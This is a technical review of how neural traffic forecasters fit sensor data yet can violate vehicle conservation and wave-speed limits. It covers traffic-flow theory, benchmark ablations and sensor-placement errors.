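# Physical consistency in learned traffic models: how predictors fit sensor data but break traffic physics, and proposed remedies

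## Traffic quantities, conservation of vehicles and how predictors are trained

Traffic prediction uses earlier measurements to forecast road conditions, such as how many vehicles will pass a point in the next hour and how fast they will go. Freeway operators use forecasts, and estimates of present traffic between their sensors, to control on-ramp signals, detect incidents and advise drivers on routes. Most predictors in current research are neural networks trained on archived road-sensor readings to reduce the gap between their output and those readings. This training does not force the predicted traffic to conserve vehicles, or congestion to spread at a physically possible speed. Physical consistency is how well a prediction meets such conditions. Judging it requires a little traffic theory, most of it from the 1950s, and an understanding of what the networks fit.

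### Flow, density, speed and occupancy

Three quantities describe traffic at a given place and time. Flow (q) is the number of vehicles that pass a fixed point per unit of time. Density (k, or ρ in some papers) is the number of vehicles per unit length of road at one moment. Speed (v) is the average speed of those vehicles. *Transportation Network Analysis, Volume I* (Boyles, Lownes and Unnikrishnan, 2025) distinguishes flow, which a detector at a fixed location measures over time, from density, which a photograph of the road shows at an instant.

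One identity ties the three together. Suppose vehicles travel at speed v with density k. During a short time Δt, every vehicle within a distance vΔt upstream of a fixed point will reach it, and that stretch of road holds kvΔt vehicles. Dividing by Δt gives

q = kv.

At 20 vehicles per kilometre and 90 km/h, the flow is 1,800 vehicles per hour. The identity q = kv holds when v is the space-mean speed, which Lighthill and Whitham (1955) use in *On kinematic waves*, a founding paper of traffic-flow theory. It is the length of a short slice of road divided by the average time that vehicles take to cross it. A plain average of the speeds of vehicles passing a point is higher, because fast vehicles make up a larger share of the vehicles passing that point than of the vehicles on the road at any moment. If 600 vehicles per hour pass at 60 km/h and another 600 at 120 km/h, the plain average is 90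 km/h, but the density is 10 + 5 = 15 vehicles per kilometre, so the space-mean speed is 1,200 / 15 = 80 km/h.

Fixed detectors do not measure density. The usual detector is a loop of wire in the pavement that responds to the metal of a vehicle above it. Bickel, Chen and colleagues (2007), in *Measuring Traffic*, describe California's network of such loops and its archive, PeMS, the source of most traffic benchmarks. There is generally a loop in each lane every half mile, and every 30 seconds it reports two numbers: how many vehicles passed, and the share of the time that a vehicle covered the loop. The second number is the occupancy. (Bickel and colleagues write k for it, which is a trap for anyone who reads their paper beside the traffic-flow literature.)

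Turning occupancy into density requires a vehicle length. Fan and Seibold (2012), in *A Comparison of Data-Fitted First Order Traffic Models*, divide occupancy by an assumed average length of 5 metres, so an occupancy of 10% becomes 20 vehicles per kilometre in that lane. Dividing a flow of 1,200 vehicles per hour by that density gives a speed of 60 km/h. If most of those vehicles were trucks and the average length was 8 metres, the density would be 12.5 vehicles per kilometre and the speed 96 km/h. Two loops placed close together can measure speed directly by timing a vehicle between them, but most Californian loops were single when Bickel and colleagues wrote. Some of the speeds and densities that later researchers treat as measured are therefore inferred, even when the detectors work properly.

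### Counting vehicles on a stretch of road

Take a stretch of freeway with a detector at each end and no ramps between them. The number of vehicles on it, n, changes only when vehicles cross one end or the other. Over a time Δt,

n(t + Δt) − n(t) = (q_in − q_out) Δt.

Over five minutes, an upstream flow of 1,800 vehicles per hour brings 150 vehicles into the stretch, and a downstream flow of 1,500 takes 125 out. If the stretch is one kilometre long, its density must rise by 25 vehicles per kilometre. This check uses only arithmetic and requires no knowledge of how people drive.

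The version for a single point follows by shrinking the stretch, which is also how *Discontinuous Galerkin method for macroscopic traffic flow models on networks* (2020) reaches it. On a short length Δx the number of vehicles is kΔx. Substituting this and dividing both sides by Δx and Δt leaves the rate of change of density on the left, and on the right the difference between the flows at the two ends, per unit length. In the limit,

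∂k/∂t + ∂q/∂x = 0.

This is the conservation law, under which density rises over time wherever flow falls along the direction of travel. To account for ramps, *Macroscopic traffic flow models*, a chapter of TU Delft lecture notes, replaces the zero on the right with r − s, where r is for vehicles entering and s for vehicles leaving. Both must be rates per length of road for the units to agree. *Theoretical vs. Empirical Classification and Prediction of Congested Traffic States* (2009) therefore spreads a ramp's inflow evenly over the length of ramp that drivers effectively use, so 600 vehicles per hour merging along 300 metres contribute r = 2,000 vehicles per hour per kilometre there.

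Boyles and colleagues derive the same law in a second way. They number the vehicles in the order they enter the road and define N(x, t) as the number of the vehicle at position x at time t, smoothed so that it varies continuously. At a fixed place, N grows at the rate at which vehicles pass, so the flow is q = ∂N/∂t. At a fixed time, N decreases downstream because the vehicles ahead entered earlier, so the density is k = −∂N/∂x. Since the order of differentiation does not matter for a smooth function, ∂k/∂t + ∂q/∂x = 0. Flow and density fields derived from any single smooth N therefore conserve vehicles.

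### The fundamental diagram and the LWR model

The conservation law is one equation with two unknowns, so it is not enough to predict how traffic will evolve. Lighthill and Whitham added the hypothesis that, on a uniform stretch of road, the flow at any point is a function of the density there, q = Q(k). The graph of this function is called the fundamental diagram. Flow is zero on an empty road and again at the jam density, where vehicles stand packed together. It reaches its maximum, the capacity of the road, at a density in between called the critical density. Traffic flows freely below the critical density and is congested above it.

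Their evidence for the curve was patchy. For a three-lane section of the Great West Road, they combined speed and flow data at low densities with spacing and speed data at high densities. Between the two they had a single point, measured where a long stopped queue had started to move again. That point put capacity at around 4,700 vehicles per hour, but according to a footnote, the researcher who supplied the value had come to regard 3,200 as more typical. Modern detectors give far more points, but the curve is still hard to determine. In the Minnesota loop data that Fan and Seibold plot, flow is almost a perfect function of density when traffic is light, but the points spread widely once it is congested.

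A common simplification is a triangular diagram, with one straight line for free traffic and one for congested traffic. Three numbers fix it. Take a lane with a free speed of 100 km/h, a capacity of 2,000 vehicles per hour and a jam density of 120 vehicles per kilometre. The critical density is 2,000/100 = 20 vehicles per kilometre. The congested branch then has to fall from 2,000 to zero between densities of 20 and 120, and its slope follows from the formula in *Optimal Finite-Horizon LQR Control for Traffic Flow via Variable Speed Limits* (2026):

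w = (free speed × critical density) / (jam density − critical density) = (100 × 20) / (120 − 20) = 20 km/h.

Putting the diagram into the conservation law gives the Lighthill–Whitham–Richards (LWR) model, ∂k/∂t + ∂Q(k)/∂x = 0. Richards proposed an equivalent model in 1956, independently of Lighthill and Whitham. Small changes in density travel along the road at a speed equal to the slope of the diagram. In the example, they move downstream with the vehicles at 100 km/h in free traffic and upstream at 20 km/h in congestion.

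Large changes form shocks, which are moving boundaries between two traffic states. The tail of a queue is the familiar case. The derivatives in the conservation law do not exist at a shock, but the counting argument still works. Let the shock move at speed u between state A upstream and state B downstream. Relative to the shock, vehicles arrive at speed v_A − u, so k_A(v_A − u) of them reach it per hour, and k_B(v_B − u) leave it on the other side. No vehicle can vanish at the boundary, so the two rates are equal, and with q = kv this gives

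u = (q_B − q_A) / (k_B − k_A).

Suppose free traffic at 15 vehicles per kilometre and 1,500 vehicles per hour meets a queue at 60 vehicles per kilometre and 1,200 vehicles per hour. Both states lie on the triangular diagram, the first at 100 km/h and the second at 20 km/h. The shock speed is (1,200 − 1,500)/(60 − 15), or about −6.7 km/h, so the tail of the queue moves upstream. Vehicles join the queue at 1,600 per hour, more than the 1,500 that pass a fixed point, because the tail is moving toward them. The tail takes about seven minutes to travel between two detectors half a mile apart, during which the upstream detector reads 100 km/h and the downstream one reads 20 km/h.

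The slopes of the diagram also limit how fast changes in traffic can travel. As Boyles and colleagues point out, a shock's speed is the slope of the line between two points on the curve, so no shock can travel faster than the curve's steepest slopes allow. In the example, nothing travels downstream faster than 100 km/h or upstream faster than 20 km/h, so a lane closure five kilometres ahead takes at least fifteen minutes to affect traffic here. The state at a given place and time depends only on earlier states inside a wedge of space and time bounded by these two speeds.

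### Which parts of the theory to trust

LWR is a fairly crude approximation. It allows only states on the curve, and its vehicles change speed instantly when density changes. In *Traffic state estimation on highway*, Seo, Bayen and colleagues (2017) list well-known phenomena that it cannot reproduce, including the capacity drop (the fall in a bottleneck's outflow once a queue has formed) and stop-and-go waves. The model can carry an existing jam front, but it has no mechanism for small disturbances to grow into one. Lighthill and Whitham themselves confined the theory to long, crowded roads, where any further increase in density lowers the mean speed.

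The Aw–Rascle–Zhang or ARZ model keeps the conservation law and replaces the fixed link between density and speed with a second equation:

∂(v − V(k))/∂t + v ∂(v − V(k))/∂x = −(v − V(k))/τ.

Here V(k) is the equilibrium speed, which the fundamental diagram assigns to density k. The left side is the rate of change seen by an observer moving with the traffic, so the gap between actual and equilibrium speed closes gradually, over a time of order τ. As τ shrinks to zero, ARZ becomes LWR. Fan and Seibold interpret the model as giving each vehicle its own empty-road speed, which turns the single fundamental diagram into a family of curves and suits the spread in the data. An earlier two-equation model, by Payne and Whitham, could produce negative speeds and information that travelled faster than the vehicles, so models built from equations can also predict impossible traffic.

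All of these models share the conservation law, which needs less empirical support than their other assumptions. Seo and colleagues call an assumption strong if it needs extensive empirical validation and weak otherwise. Their typical strong assumption is the fundamental diagram, because its parameters can shift with an accident or a capacity drop, and their typical weak one is the conservation of vehicles. The TU Delft notes report the traffic engineer Papageorgiou's view that conservation is the only accurate physical law in traffic-flow theory. *Derivation of Non-Local Macroscopic Traffic Equations and Consistent Traffic Pressures* (2008) derives the law from the motion of individual vehicles without averaging over large numbers of them, so the usual objection that cars are too few to form a fluid does not apply.

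Violating the conservation law is therefore a more serious error than departing from a particular fundamental diagram. Rain, trucks or a closed lane can move real traffic off the triangular diagram, so a predicted state that lies off it may be correct. But if all entrances and exits are counted, a prediction that puts 25 extra vehicles on a stretch they never entered is wrong however people drive. The limits on wave speed are less certain than conservation because they are slopes of the diagram and share its uncertainty.

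### How a standard forecaster learns

Learned forecasters mostly do not use this theory and treat the sensors as a set of related time series. Graph neural networks, which pass information between connected points, became the standard tool around 2018. *Graph Neural Network for Traffic Forecasting* (Jiang and Luo, 2021) reviews 212 papers from 2018 to 2020. In *Diffusion Convolutional Recurrent Neural Network*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2017) trained an influential early example, DCRNN, on detector speeds from Los Angeles (the METR-LA dataset, 207 sensors) and the San Francisco Bay Area (PEMS-BAY, 325 sensors).

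DCRNN uses a window of past readings from a set of sensors to predict a window of future readings at the same sensors. It represents the road network as an adjacency matrix, a table of how strongly each pair of sensors is connected. Li and colleagues computed each entry from the road distance between two sensors, as exp(−distance²/σ²), and set it to zero beyond a cutoff distance. The network mixes each sensor's readings with those of sensors one step away on the resulting graph, two steps away and so on, both upstream and downstream, with a trainable weight for each step. A recurrent network repeats this mixing at each time in the past window and passes its final state to a second recurrent network, which produces the forecast one time step at a time. Early in training, the second network receives the true previous reading as input. As training continues, it increasingly receives its own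 previous output instead, because true future readings are unavailable when forecasting.

The mixing step, called diffusion, is a random walk on the graph of sensors, and its link to traffic is an analogy. In these experiments it spreads speed, which is not conserved, and its weights are learned without physical constraints. The method forecast well by the standards of its time. One hour ahead on METR-LA, its average percentage error was 10.5%, against 13.0% for a forecast from historical averages.

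Later work has mostly changed how models mix information from different sensors. *Neural Architecture Search for Traffic Prediction* (2026) lists matrices that record distance, matrices that record only which road segments connect, and matrices learned from the data, which can link sensors far apart. Many recent models use attention, in which the network recalculates each sensor's weight for every input. Accuracy has improved a good deal. On PeMS04, a benchmark of Californian flow readings, *Addressing Spatial Indistinguishability in Spatiotemporal Prediction via Optimal Transport-Guided Masking* (2026) reports a mean absolute error of 18.08 for its own model, 27% lower than the 24.70 it reports for DCRNN.

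The frame around the network has changed much less. *Weaver* (2025) describes the usual task: twelve five-minute readings go in, twelve come out, and the training examples are overlapping two-hour windows, each starting five minutes after the last. *ST-GFM* (2026) compares its model with twelve forecasters, from DCRNN to recent attention models, and all twelve take a twelve-step window, though two of them add a longer history. The loss, the number that training reduces, is typically an average error. *PHGNet* (2026) writes it out for H forecast steps and N sensors:

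loss = (1/HN) Σᵢ Σⱼ |yᵢⱼ − ŷᵢⱼ|,

where y is the reading at step i and sensor j, and ŷ is the forecast of it. Li and colleagues describe their training in different terms, as maximising the likelihood of the observed future series, but the target is again the readings at the sensors.

Each term of this sum involves one sensor at one time. Suppose one forecaster overestimates the five-minute count at an upstream detector by 25 vehicles and underestimates the count at the next detector by 25, while another overestimates both by 25. The two have the same loss, but the first forecast implies 50 surplus vehicles on the road between the detectors and the second implies none.

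The dataset also limits which traffic quantities a predictor can be trained to output. METR-LA and PEMS-BAY hold speeds, while the standard target on PEMS03, PEMS04, PEMS07 and PEMS08 is flow, according to *GAS-PFN* (2026). A forecaster that outputs only speed does not predict how many vehicles there are. One that outputs only flow implies a change in the number of vehicles between two detectors, but gives no density to compare it with. A smaller problem is that these datasets commonly use zero to mark a missing value, so *GAS-PFN* follows standard practice and leaves zero-valued targets out of the training loss and the error metrics. This also excludes true zeros, such as the flow past a detector in a standing jam.

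### Forecasting and state estimation

The previous section's set-up concerns forecasting, which predicts future readings at sensors whose past readings were in the training data. State estimation instead reconstructs traffic at places or times without readings, usually on the road between detectors. In *When Does Physics Beat Data?*, Lazareva and Tarakanov (2026) leave DCRNN and similar networks out of their comparisons because a model that predicts the future at monitored sensors is not an estimator for unmonitored places. They test estimators by hiding some sensors entirely, called held-out sensors, and comparing the reconstructed density with the hidden readings.

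Physical inconsistency matters in both tasks but shows up differently. A forecaster predicts values at isolated points, and an operator can check every one against new readings within the hour. Checking conservation also requires combining readings from neighbouring detectors and accounting for the vehicles between them. An estimator's output covers the whole road, so one can calculate at any point how far the predicted field is from satisfying a traffic equation. This error is called the residual, and physics-informed neural networks are trained to keep it small as well as to fit the data. However, except in tests with held-out sensors, there are no later readings with which to correct the estimate.

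Estimating density can also build in the assumption being tested. If a dataset records both flow and speed, density follows from q = kv, but if it records only speed, researchers have to estimate density from a fundamental diagram. A model that enforces the same diagram will then agree with the "data" partly because the density values were derived from that diagram. Lazareva and Tarakanov excluded speed-only roads from their experiments for this reason.

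## How a model can fit every sensor and still predict impossible traffic

The criticism of learned traffic models is that a low error does not show that a model has learned how traffic moves, because training scores each sensor reading separately, many different states of the road would produce the same readings, and nothing in the training loss favours the states that are physically possible. Researchers in forecasting, state estimation and travel demand have each argued for parts of this criticism, and some parts have better support than others.

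### Scoring readings one at a time

A loss that sums separate errors makes a statistical assumption about them. *Probabilistic Traffic Forecasting with Dynamic Regression* (2023) explains that mean squared error assumes the errors are unrelated over time and that errors at different sensors are independent draws from the same Gaussian distribution. Training on mean absolute error assumes a Laplace distribution instead. *Error Adjustment Based on Spatiotemporal Correlation Fusion for Traffic Forecasting* (2025) makes the same point about squared error. Both papers model the correlations between errors, which is a statistical correction and does not involve counting vehicles.

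For a stretch of road with a detector at each end, let e₁ be the error in the forecast inflow and e₂ the error in the forecast outflow. Then

e₁² + e₂² = ½(e₁ + e₂)² + ½(e₁ − e₂)².

The difference e₁ − e₂ is the error in the implied change in the number of vehicles on the stretch. Squared-error training penalises this error, but no more heavily than an overestimate shared by both detectors, which leaves the number of vehicles correct.

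Take a three-lane kilometre without ramps that holds 330 vehicles. At a jam density of 120 vehicles per kilometre in each lane, it can hold 360. In the next five minutes 130 vehicles enter and 110 leave, so 350 remain. A forecaster that predicts 145 in and 95 out errs by 15 vehicles at each detector, but its forecast implies 330 + 145 − 95 = 380 vehicles, 20 more than the road can hold. (Traffic this dense would usually pass fewer vehicles than in the example, but the check does not depend on a fundamental diagram.)

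Errors of this size are common. In the example, 15 vehicles is 12% of the inflow and 14% of the outflow. On the PeMS04 benchmark, *Bilevel Graph Structure Learning, Revisited* (Kim and Jang, 2026) reports an average error of about 21 vehicles per five-minute count for a conventionally trained graph network. *Do We Really Need Adaptive Global Spatial Attention for Traffic Forecasting?* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports errors of about 12% for the forecasters tested on the same benchmark.

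This can happen even when the road is not nearly full. Suppose the same kilometre holds 25 vehicles, all travelling at 100 km/h, so about 208 pass each detector in five minutes. If a forecaster underestimates the inflow by 15 vehicles and overestimates the outflow by 15, an error of 7% at each end, its forecasts imply that the kilometre will hold minus five vehicles. A short stretch of free-flowing road holds few vehicles compared with the number that pass through it, so small percentage errors in the flows can exceed the number of vehicles on the road.

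How often forecasts fail in this way depends on how errors at neighbouring sensors vary together, which average error does not measure. A forecaster that misses a surge in demand tends to underestimate both counts, so the errors partly cancel when one count is subtracted from the other. Errors with opposite signs widen the difference instead, and if they persist, the imbalance accumulates. An imbalance of five vehicles per step adds up to 60 over the usual twelve-step forecast.

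A model scored separately at each sensor can still produce a balanced forecast. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error at each sensor is the average over all possible futures. If inflow minus outflow equals the change in vehicles on the road in every future, the same is true of the averages. The median at each sensor minimises expected absolute error, the more common loss, but medians need not balance. Suppose three futures are equally likely, with inflows of 100, 130 and 130 vehicles and outflows of 100, 100 and 130. The number of vehicles on the road changes by 0, 30 and 0. The median inflow exceeds the median outflow by 30, but the median change is 0. Even a forecaster that minimised absolute error perfectly could therefore break conservation.

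Averaging also blurs shocks. Traffic at a detector might move at 20 km/h if the tail of a queue has reached it and at 100 km/h if it hasn't. If both are equally likely, the average is 60 km/h, a speed that occurs in neither case.

Physical consistency may not matter to someone who needs only the next reading at a monitored detector. For some uses, even a model with no account of how congestion spreads is good enough. *Low-Rank Cyclostationarity Predictive Routing Is Almost as Good as Real-Time Data-based Routing* (2026) tests a travel-time predictor on 5,000 road segments in Seoul. The predictor relies on weekly repetition and uses only the preceding week's data. On long routes its average regret, the time lost compared with the best route, was 1.23 minutes. In the worst tenth of cases it did about as well as a method with data ten minutes old. Real detector counts also do not balance exactly,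 so a forecaster that reproduced them perfectly would fail a strict conservation test.

The objection is stronger when an operator needs to know the number of vehicles between detectors, for example to keep a queue from blocking an exit. Attari, Fan and Royset (2026), in *Understanding Data Influence in Transportation Networks*, warn that implausible predictions can lead to ineffective or counterproductive actions. They use this warning to motivate their method and do not measure the harm.

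### Many traffic states fit the same readings

*PMA-Diffusion* (2025) treats state estimation as an inverse problem, which means recovering a whole field of values from partial measurements. Many inverse problems have no unique solution, or have solutions that change greatly with small errors in the data. In those cases, a meaningful answer requires some assumption beyond the measurements.

It is easy to construct alternatives that fit equally well. Place detectors at regular intervals L along a road, and suppose an estimated density k(x, t) matches every reading. Then so does

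k(x, t) + a sin²(πx/L)

for any a, because the added term is zero at every detector. It puts aL/2 extra vehicles on each stretch. With detectors 0.8 kilometres apart and a equal to 50 vehicles per kilometre, that is 20 vehicles. If a rises and falls while the flows at the detectors stay the same, those vehicles appear from nowhere and vanish again. A loss computed only at the detectors is identical for all these fields.

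Conservation rules out vehicles that appear and disappear like this, but more than one traffic state can still fit the same sensor readings. Suppose two detectors both report 1,500 vehicles per hour per lane at 100 km/h, a density of 15 vehicles per kilometre. Traffic may be flowing freely between them. Alternatively, a steep or narrow spot between them may be letting through only 1,500 vehicles per hour per lane, with a standing queue 400 metres long behind it. On the triangular diagram of the previous section, a queue with that flow has a density of 45 vehicles per kilometre. Both cases conserve vehicles, because the flow is 1,500 everywhere, but the second has 12 more vehicles in each lane. Only earlier counts could distinguish them, because 12 more vehicles per lane entered the stretch than left it while the queue was forming.

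A forecaster outputs nothing between detectors, so an error about the hidden queue cannot show up in its output in the same way. But the two cases will develop differently if demand rises, because the existing queue will reach the upstream detector sooner than a new one would. A forecaster given only recent readings must infer the queue from those readings or from what usually happens there at that hour.

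### Why the loss does not select the physical state

Where the sensor readings do not determine a model's predictions, the network's structure, starting weights and training procedure do, and these may have nothing to do with how vehicles move. Attari and colleagues note that networks such as DCRNN incorporate the road layout but generally do not impose flow conservation on learning or prediction. Even with the road layout, the trained weights can make a rise in upstream flow lower the downstream forecast for no physical reason.

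Sensor readings come from traffic that obeys conservation, so a network can learn some of conservation's effects from them, especially when detectors are accurate and closely spaced. The gap between fitting the sensors and predicting realistic traffic widens as detectors become sparser. On Californian corridors, Lazareva and Tarakanov found that a network without a physics term fitted the observed sensors best but did worse than physics-informed networks at held-out sensors.

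A network's design can also steer it toward physically possible traffic, separately from the loss. *Incorporating Kinematic Wave Theory into a Deep Learning Method* (2021) describes a network that estimates speeds across a road from the tracks of a few vehicles. Its filters are shaped to follow the directions in which traffic disturbances travel. Compared with ordinary filters, they reduced overfitting and made the estimated speeds more physically correct. So fitting the data had not been enough to keep the ordinary network from producing less plausible traffic.

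The conclusion that a good fit is weak evidence of understanding appears most plainly in work on travel demand. *Decision Aware Origin-Destination Demand Estimation with Structurally Constrained Data* (2026) looks at estimating how many trips people make between each pair of places. In one constructed example, 300 historical samples break the physical constraints of the current system, and their average lies away from the feasible region. The paper concludes that a predictor may fit historical data well overall and still be misaligned with the structure of the present system. The example's data are artificial and chosen to show the problem, and estimating demand is a different task from forecasting at detectors.

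Error scores alone cannot show whether traffic forecasters have learned how congestion spreads. A more direct test is to change the information a forecaster receives about the road and see whether its errors grow.

### Replacing the road graph with a random one

The graphs in traffic benchmarks only approximate the road network. Velikonivtsev, Bazhenov and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Urban Traffic Forecasting on Metropolis-Scale Road Networks*, point out that researchers link sensors by distance because the standard datasets do not include real road connections. Most freeway sensors have only two direct neighbours, the ones just before and after them on the same road, but the number of links per sensor varies widely between datasets. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *LargeST*, count between 1.0 and 1.6 links per sensor in PeMS03, PeMS04, PeMS07 and PeMS08, but about 24 in their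 own dataset of 716 San Diego sensors.

In *General Semantic Knowledge Infusion for Spatio-Temporal Traffic Forecasting*, thor Straten, Wölker and colleagues (2026) replaced the distance-based matrix for that San Diego dataset with others. They focused mainly on matrices that link sensors with similar surroundings, such as business districts, according to the open database Wikidata. As a control, they also tried a matrix with as many links as the original but between randomly chosen sensors. The table gives the average errors over 11 runs, in vehicles per 15-minute count, for five forecasters, one of them in two versions. The last column gives the errors Liu and colleagues had reported for the same forecasters with the distance-based matrix.

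| Forecaster | Distance graph | Random graph | Change | Earlier benchmark result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STGCN | 20.91 | 20.13 | −3.7% | 20.35 |
| DCRNN | 30.84 | 27.12 | −12.1% | 20.86 |
| Graph WaveNet, fixed graph | 19.15 | 19.45 | +1.6% | none |
| Graph WaveNet, with learned graph | 18.32 | 18.72 | +2.1% | 18.12 |
| D2STGNN | 20.82 | 18.07 | −13.2% | 17.38 |
| STTN | 19.27 | 19.16 | −0.6% | none |

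Four of the six models did better with random links, which would suggest that the real road layout made most of them less accurate, but the two largest improvements are doubtful. DCRNN's results varied widely between runs. Thor Straten and colleagues give a variance of 46 for the original version, or a standard deviation of nearly 7 vehicles, so a drop of 3.7 in its error means little. D2STGNN's results were stable, but its error with the original graph was unusually high. Liu and colleagues had obtained an error of 17.38 with the distance graph, which is lower than the random-graph result.

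In each of the remaining four rows, the random graph changed the error by less than 4%, and in two it increased the error slightly. STGCN and the fixed version of Graph WaveNet are the most informative cases because they have no learned graph to compensate for the random one. They received information from arbitrary sensors across San Diego and still forecast about as well as before.

### Freezing the learned graph

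Many newer forecasters adjust their graph during training, and researchers tend to credit the gain in accuracy to the better graph. Kim and Jang tested this for bilevel graph learning, a method with two nested loops. The inner loop trains the forecaster for ten steps on the same batch. The outer loop then adjusts the strength of the graph's links to reduce the error on separate validation data. Kim and Jang kept the inner loop and switched off the outer one, so the graph never changed.

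On PeMS04, the average error was 20.93 vehicles with conventional training, 19.75 with the full method, and 20.01 with the graph frozen. Freezing the graph therefore kept 78% of the improvement. It kept 81% on PeMS08 and 101% on PeMS07, where adjusting the graph made no measurable difference. Most of the gain came from the repeated training steps. On PeMS04, the gain grew with the number of inner steps, up to the ten used in the main experiment.

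This experiment tests whether changing the graph helps. The frozen network still passed information along the distance-based links, and the outer loop could only reweight existing links, not add new ones. Liu and colleagues count 865 links among 883 sensors in the released PeMS07 graph, which leaves little to reweight. Kim and Jang say they do not claim that learned graphs are useless. But their result does mean that a gain from graph learning is poor evidence that a network has learned how traffic spreads, unless someone has also run the frozen version.

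For speed, however, Kim and Jang found that graph learning made forecasts 2.5% worse on METR-LA and only 0.7% better on PEMS-BAY. They suggest that congestion waves in speed data already follow the distance graph closely, which leaves less for graph learning to correct. If so, the road layout may matter more for forecasting speed than for forecasting flow.

### Forecasting without a graph

Another test is to remove the exchange of information between sensors altogether. *Do We Really Need Graph Neural Networks for Traffic Forecasting?* (2023) describes an early forecaster that does this by handling each sensor individually. But forecasters usually differ in many ways at once, so it is hard to tell what the graph contributes. To avoid this problem, Zhang and colleagues replaced only the part that combines information from different sensors and kept the rest of the network fixed. The average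 errors, in vehicles per five-minute count, were as follows.

| Exchange between sensors | PeMS03 | PeMS04 | PeMS07 | PeMS08 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.79 | 18.39 | 19.36 | 13.38 |
| None, with the extra layers kept | 14.76 | 18.32 | 19.03 | 13.35 |
| Average of upstream and downstream neighbours | 14.52 | 18.21 | 18.96 | 13.34 |
| Average of all sensors | 14.26 | 18.13 | 18.82 | 13.37 |
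| Attention | 14.39 | 18.12 | 18.86 | 13.33 |

The best form of exchange between sensors reduced the error by 3.4% on PeMS03 and by about 1% or less on the other datasets, compared with a version that has the same layers but no exchange. Averaging over all sensors, which ignores their locations, matched or beat averaging over nearby sensors on three datasets and was only 0.03 vehicles worse on PeMS08. It also did about as well as attention. Most of the useful information that a sensor's forecast draws from other sensors therefore seems to be the general level of traffic across the network. That would also explain why random links reduce accuracy so little, since a random sample of sensors also reflects the general level.

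These forecasters also received the time of day, a learned set of numbers for each sensor and, on three of the four datasets, the day of the week. When Zhang and colleagues removed everything except the flow readings, attention gained a consistent advantage over the plain average, although overall accuracy fell. A forecaster given the sensor's identity and the time of day can rely on the usual daily pattern there, so it has less need to infer what traffic is approaching.

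Martin, Heilig and colleagues (2026) reach a similar view from the data in *A Critical Audit of Spatiotemporal Forecasting Benchmark Datasets and Models*. In all the traffic benchmarks they examined, a sensor's next readings were more strongly correlated with its own past than with its neighbours' past. After they accounted for the sensor's own reading at the same earlier time, the link to its neighbours was fairly small, though it persisted for a long time. In the published results they list, STID, a simple network that uses the sensor's identity, the time and the day but no graph, beats DCRNN on five of six benchmarks. The graph-based D2STGNN beats STID on all six, by less than 1% on PeMS04, PeMS07 and PeMS08 but by nearly 8% on METR-LA, which again suggests that other sensors matter more for predicting speed.

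Other evidence suggests that spatial information does improve predictions. Martin and colleagues found that graph networks beat their best linear models by 15–35% on traffic data, although the graph was not the only difference between them. In San Diego, Liu and colleagues recorded an average error of 26.7 vehicles for an LSTM, a recurrent network that ignores other sensors, against 17.4 to 25.1 for the graph networks. Three hours ahead, the LSTM's error was 38.1 and the best graph network's was 21.4. These networks also differ in much besides the graph, so the whole gap cannot be attributed to spatial information, but it is too large to dismiss. Li and colleagues also found that correlations between sensors weakened quickly with distance, as expected if congestion spreads along the road.

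*Reconstructing hourly traffic on every street of a capital* (2026) uses a graph neural network to estimate traffic on Paris streets without counters. Shuffling the inputs that describe each street's position in the road network raised the average error at held-out counters by 22, while shuffling road attributes raised it by 311. When the held-out counters required extrapolation, shuffling the position inputs raised the error by 4, which is indistinguishable from zero. But the test left the graph itself in place, so the model could still pass information between connected streets.

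### What an unhelpful graph can and cannot prove

A forecaster can do well without an accurate graph and still have learned something about how traffic propagates. The distance graph describes propagation poorly because it usually assigns one fixed strength to each link, whereas changes travel downstream in free traffic and upstream in congestion, at very different speeds. The neighbour average that Zhang and colleagues tested is even cruder, giving equal weight to sensors up to five links away in both directions. Either one could therefore fail to improve a forecaster that has learned some of the physics.

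Five-minute readings also leave little delay for a network to learn in free-flowing traffic. At 100 km/h, a change in traffic travels more than eight kilometres in five minutes and passes about ten detectors spaced half a mile apart, so most of its movement falls within a single reading. In congestion, a change moving upstream at 20 km/h covers only 1.7 kilometres and passes about two detectors. The movement of changes along the road should therefore be easiest to see in congested traffic, but the benchmarks average their errors over all hours, including the many when traffic flows freely.

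Incidents look like a better test because they break the daily pattern while vehicles are still conserved. According to *Incident-Guided Spatiotemporal Traffic Forecasting* (2026), existing models capture recurrent patterns such as commuting peaks, but incidents are particularly challenging. The survey *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) reports that models trained on normal conditions forecast incidents, storms and closures poorly because such events are rare in the training data and break the regularities the models have learned.

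*Learned Network Dynamics for Model Predictive Traffic Signal Control under Incidents* (2026) compared a learned model of queues at city junctions with persistence, which assumes that each queue stays as it is. The learned model predicted queues better in normal traffic, but during incidents its error was 8.9 times that of persistence one step ahead and 5.9 times six steps ahead. Part of the reason may be that a blocked queue changes slowly, which makes persistence hard to beat. Even so, a model that had learned how queues grow and discharge should not have done so much worse.

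Forecasts during incidents can also be poor simply because the model lacks information about the incident. A crash reduces the road's capacity, but no detector registers this until the effects reach it, so even a model that obeyed the conservation law exactly would miss the crash. *CASTANET* (Kitahara, Shirakami et al., 2026) added accident records from Tokyo to its forecaster's inputs, and its error was 4.0% lower than that of the best existing method overall and 10.1% lower in incident conditions. Missing information therefore probably explains some of the difficulty. Separating this from a failure to learn how traffic moves would require giving the forecaster the closure as an input, then checking whether the queue it predicts grows by the right number of vehicles.

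## Errors in where sensors are and what they are recorded as measuring

Checking whether a predicted queue grows by the right number of vehicles only works if the detectors are where the archive lists them and count the traffic they are supposed to count. Often they don't. A forecaster can stay accurate anyway, because the same faulty readings serve for training and for testing. State estimation and conservation checks are more exposed, because they combine readings from different detectors with distances, lane counts and ramp positions. (Even a correctly recorded detector measures traffic at a fixed point, which differs from what a moving vehicle measures, but that is a separate problem.)

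### Wrong position along the road

Suppose a stop-and-go wave takes three minutes to travel between two detectors. The archive lists the detectors as 1.0 km apart, so the wave appears to move at 20 km/h. If they are really 0.7 km apart, its speed is 14 km/h.

A wave speed calculated from a wrong sensor position can look normal. *Calibrating Adaptive Smoothing Methods for Freeway Traffic Reconstruction* (Ji, Gloudemans and colleagues, 2026) reports congested wave speeds of 19.7 to 21.0 km/h in the four lanes of a freeway near Nashville. Coarse timing adds a further error. With 30-second readings, the measured delay between two sensors recorded as 1 km apart could be anywhere from 2.5 to 3.5 minutes, which alone gives an apparent speed of anywhere from 17 to 24 km/h. Averaging over many waves reduces the timing error but not the position error.

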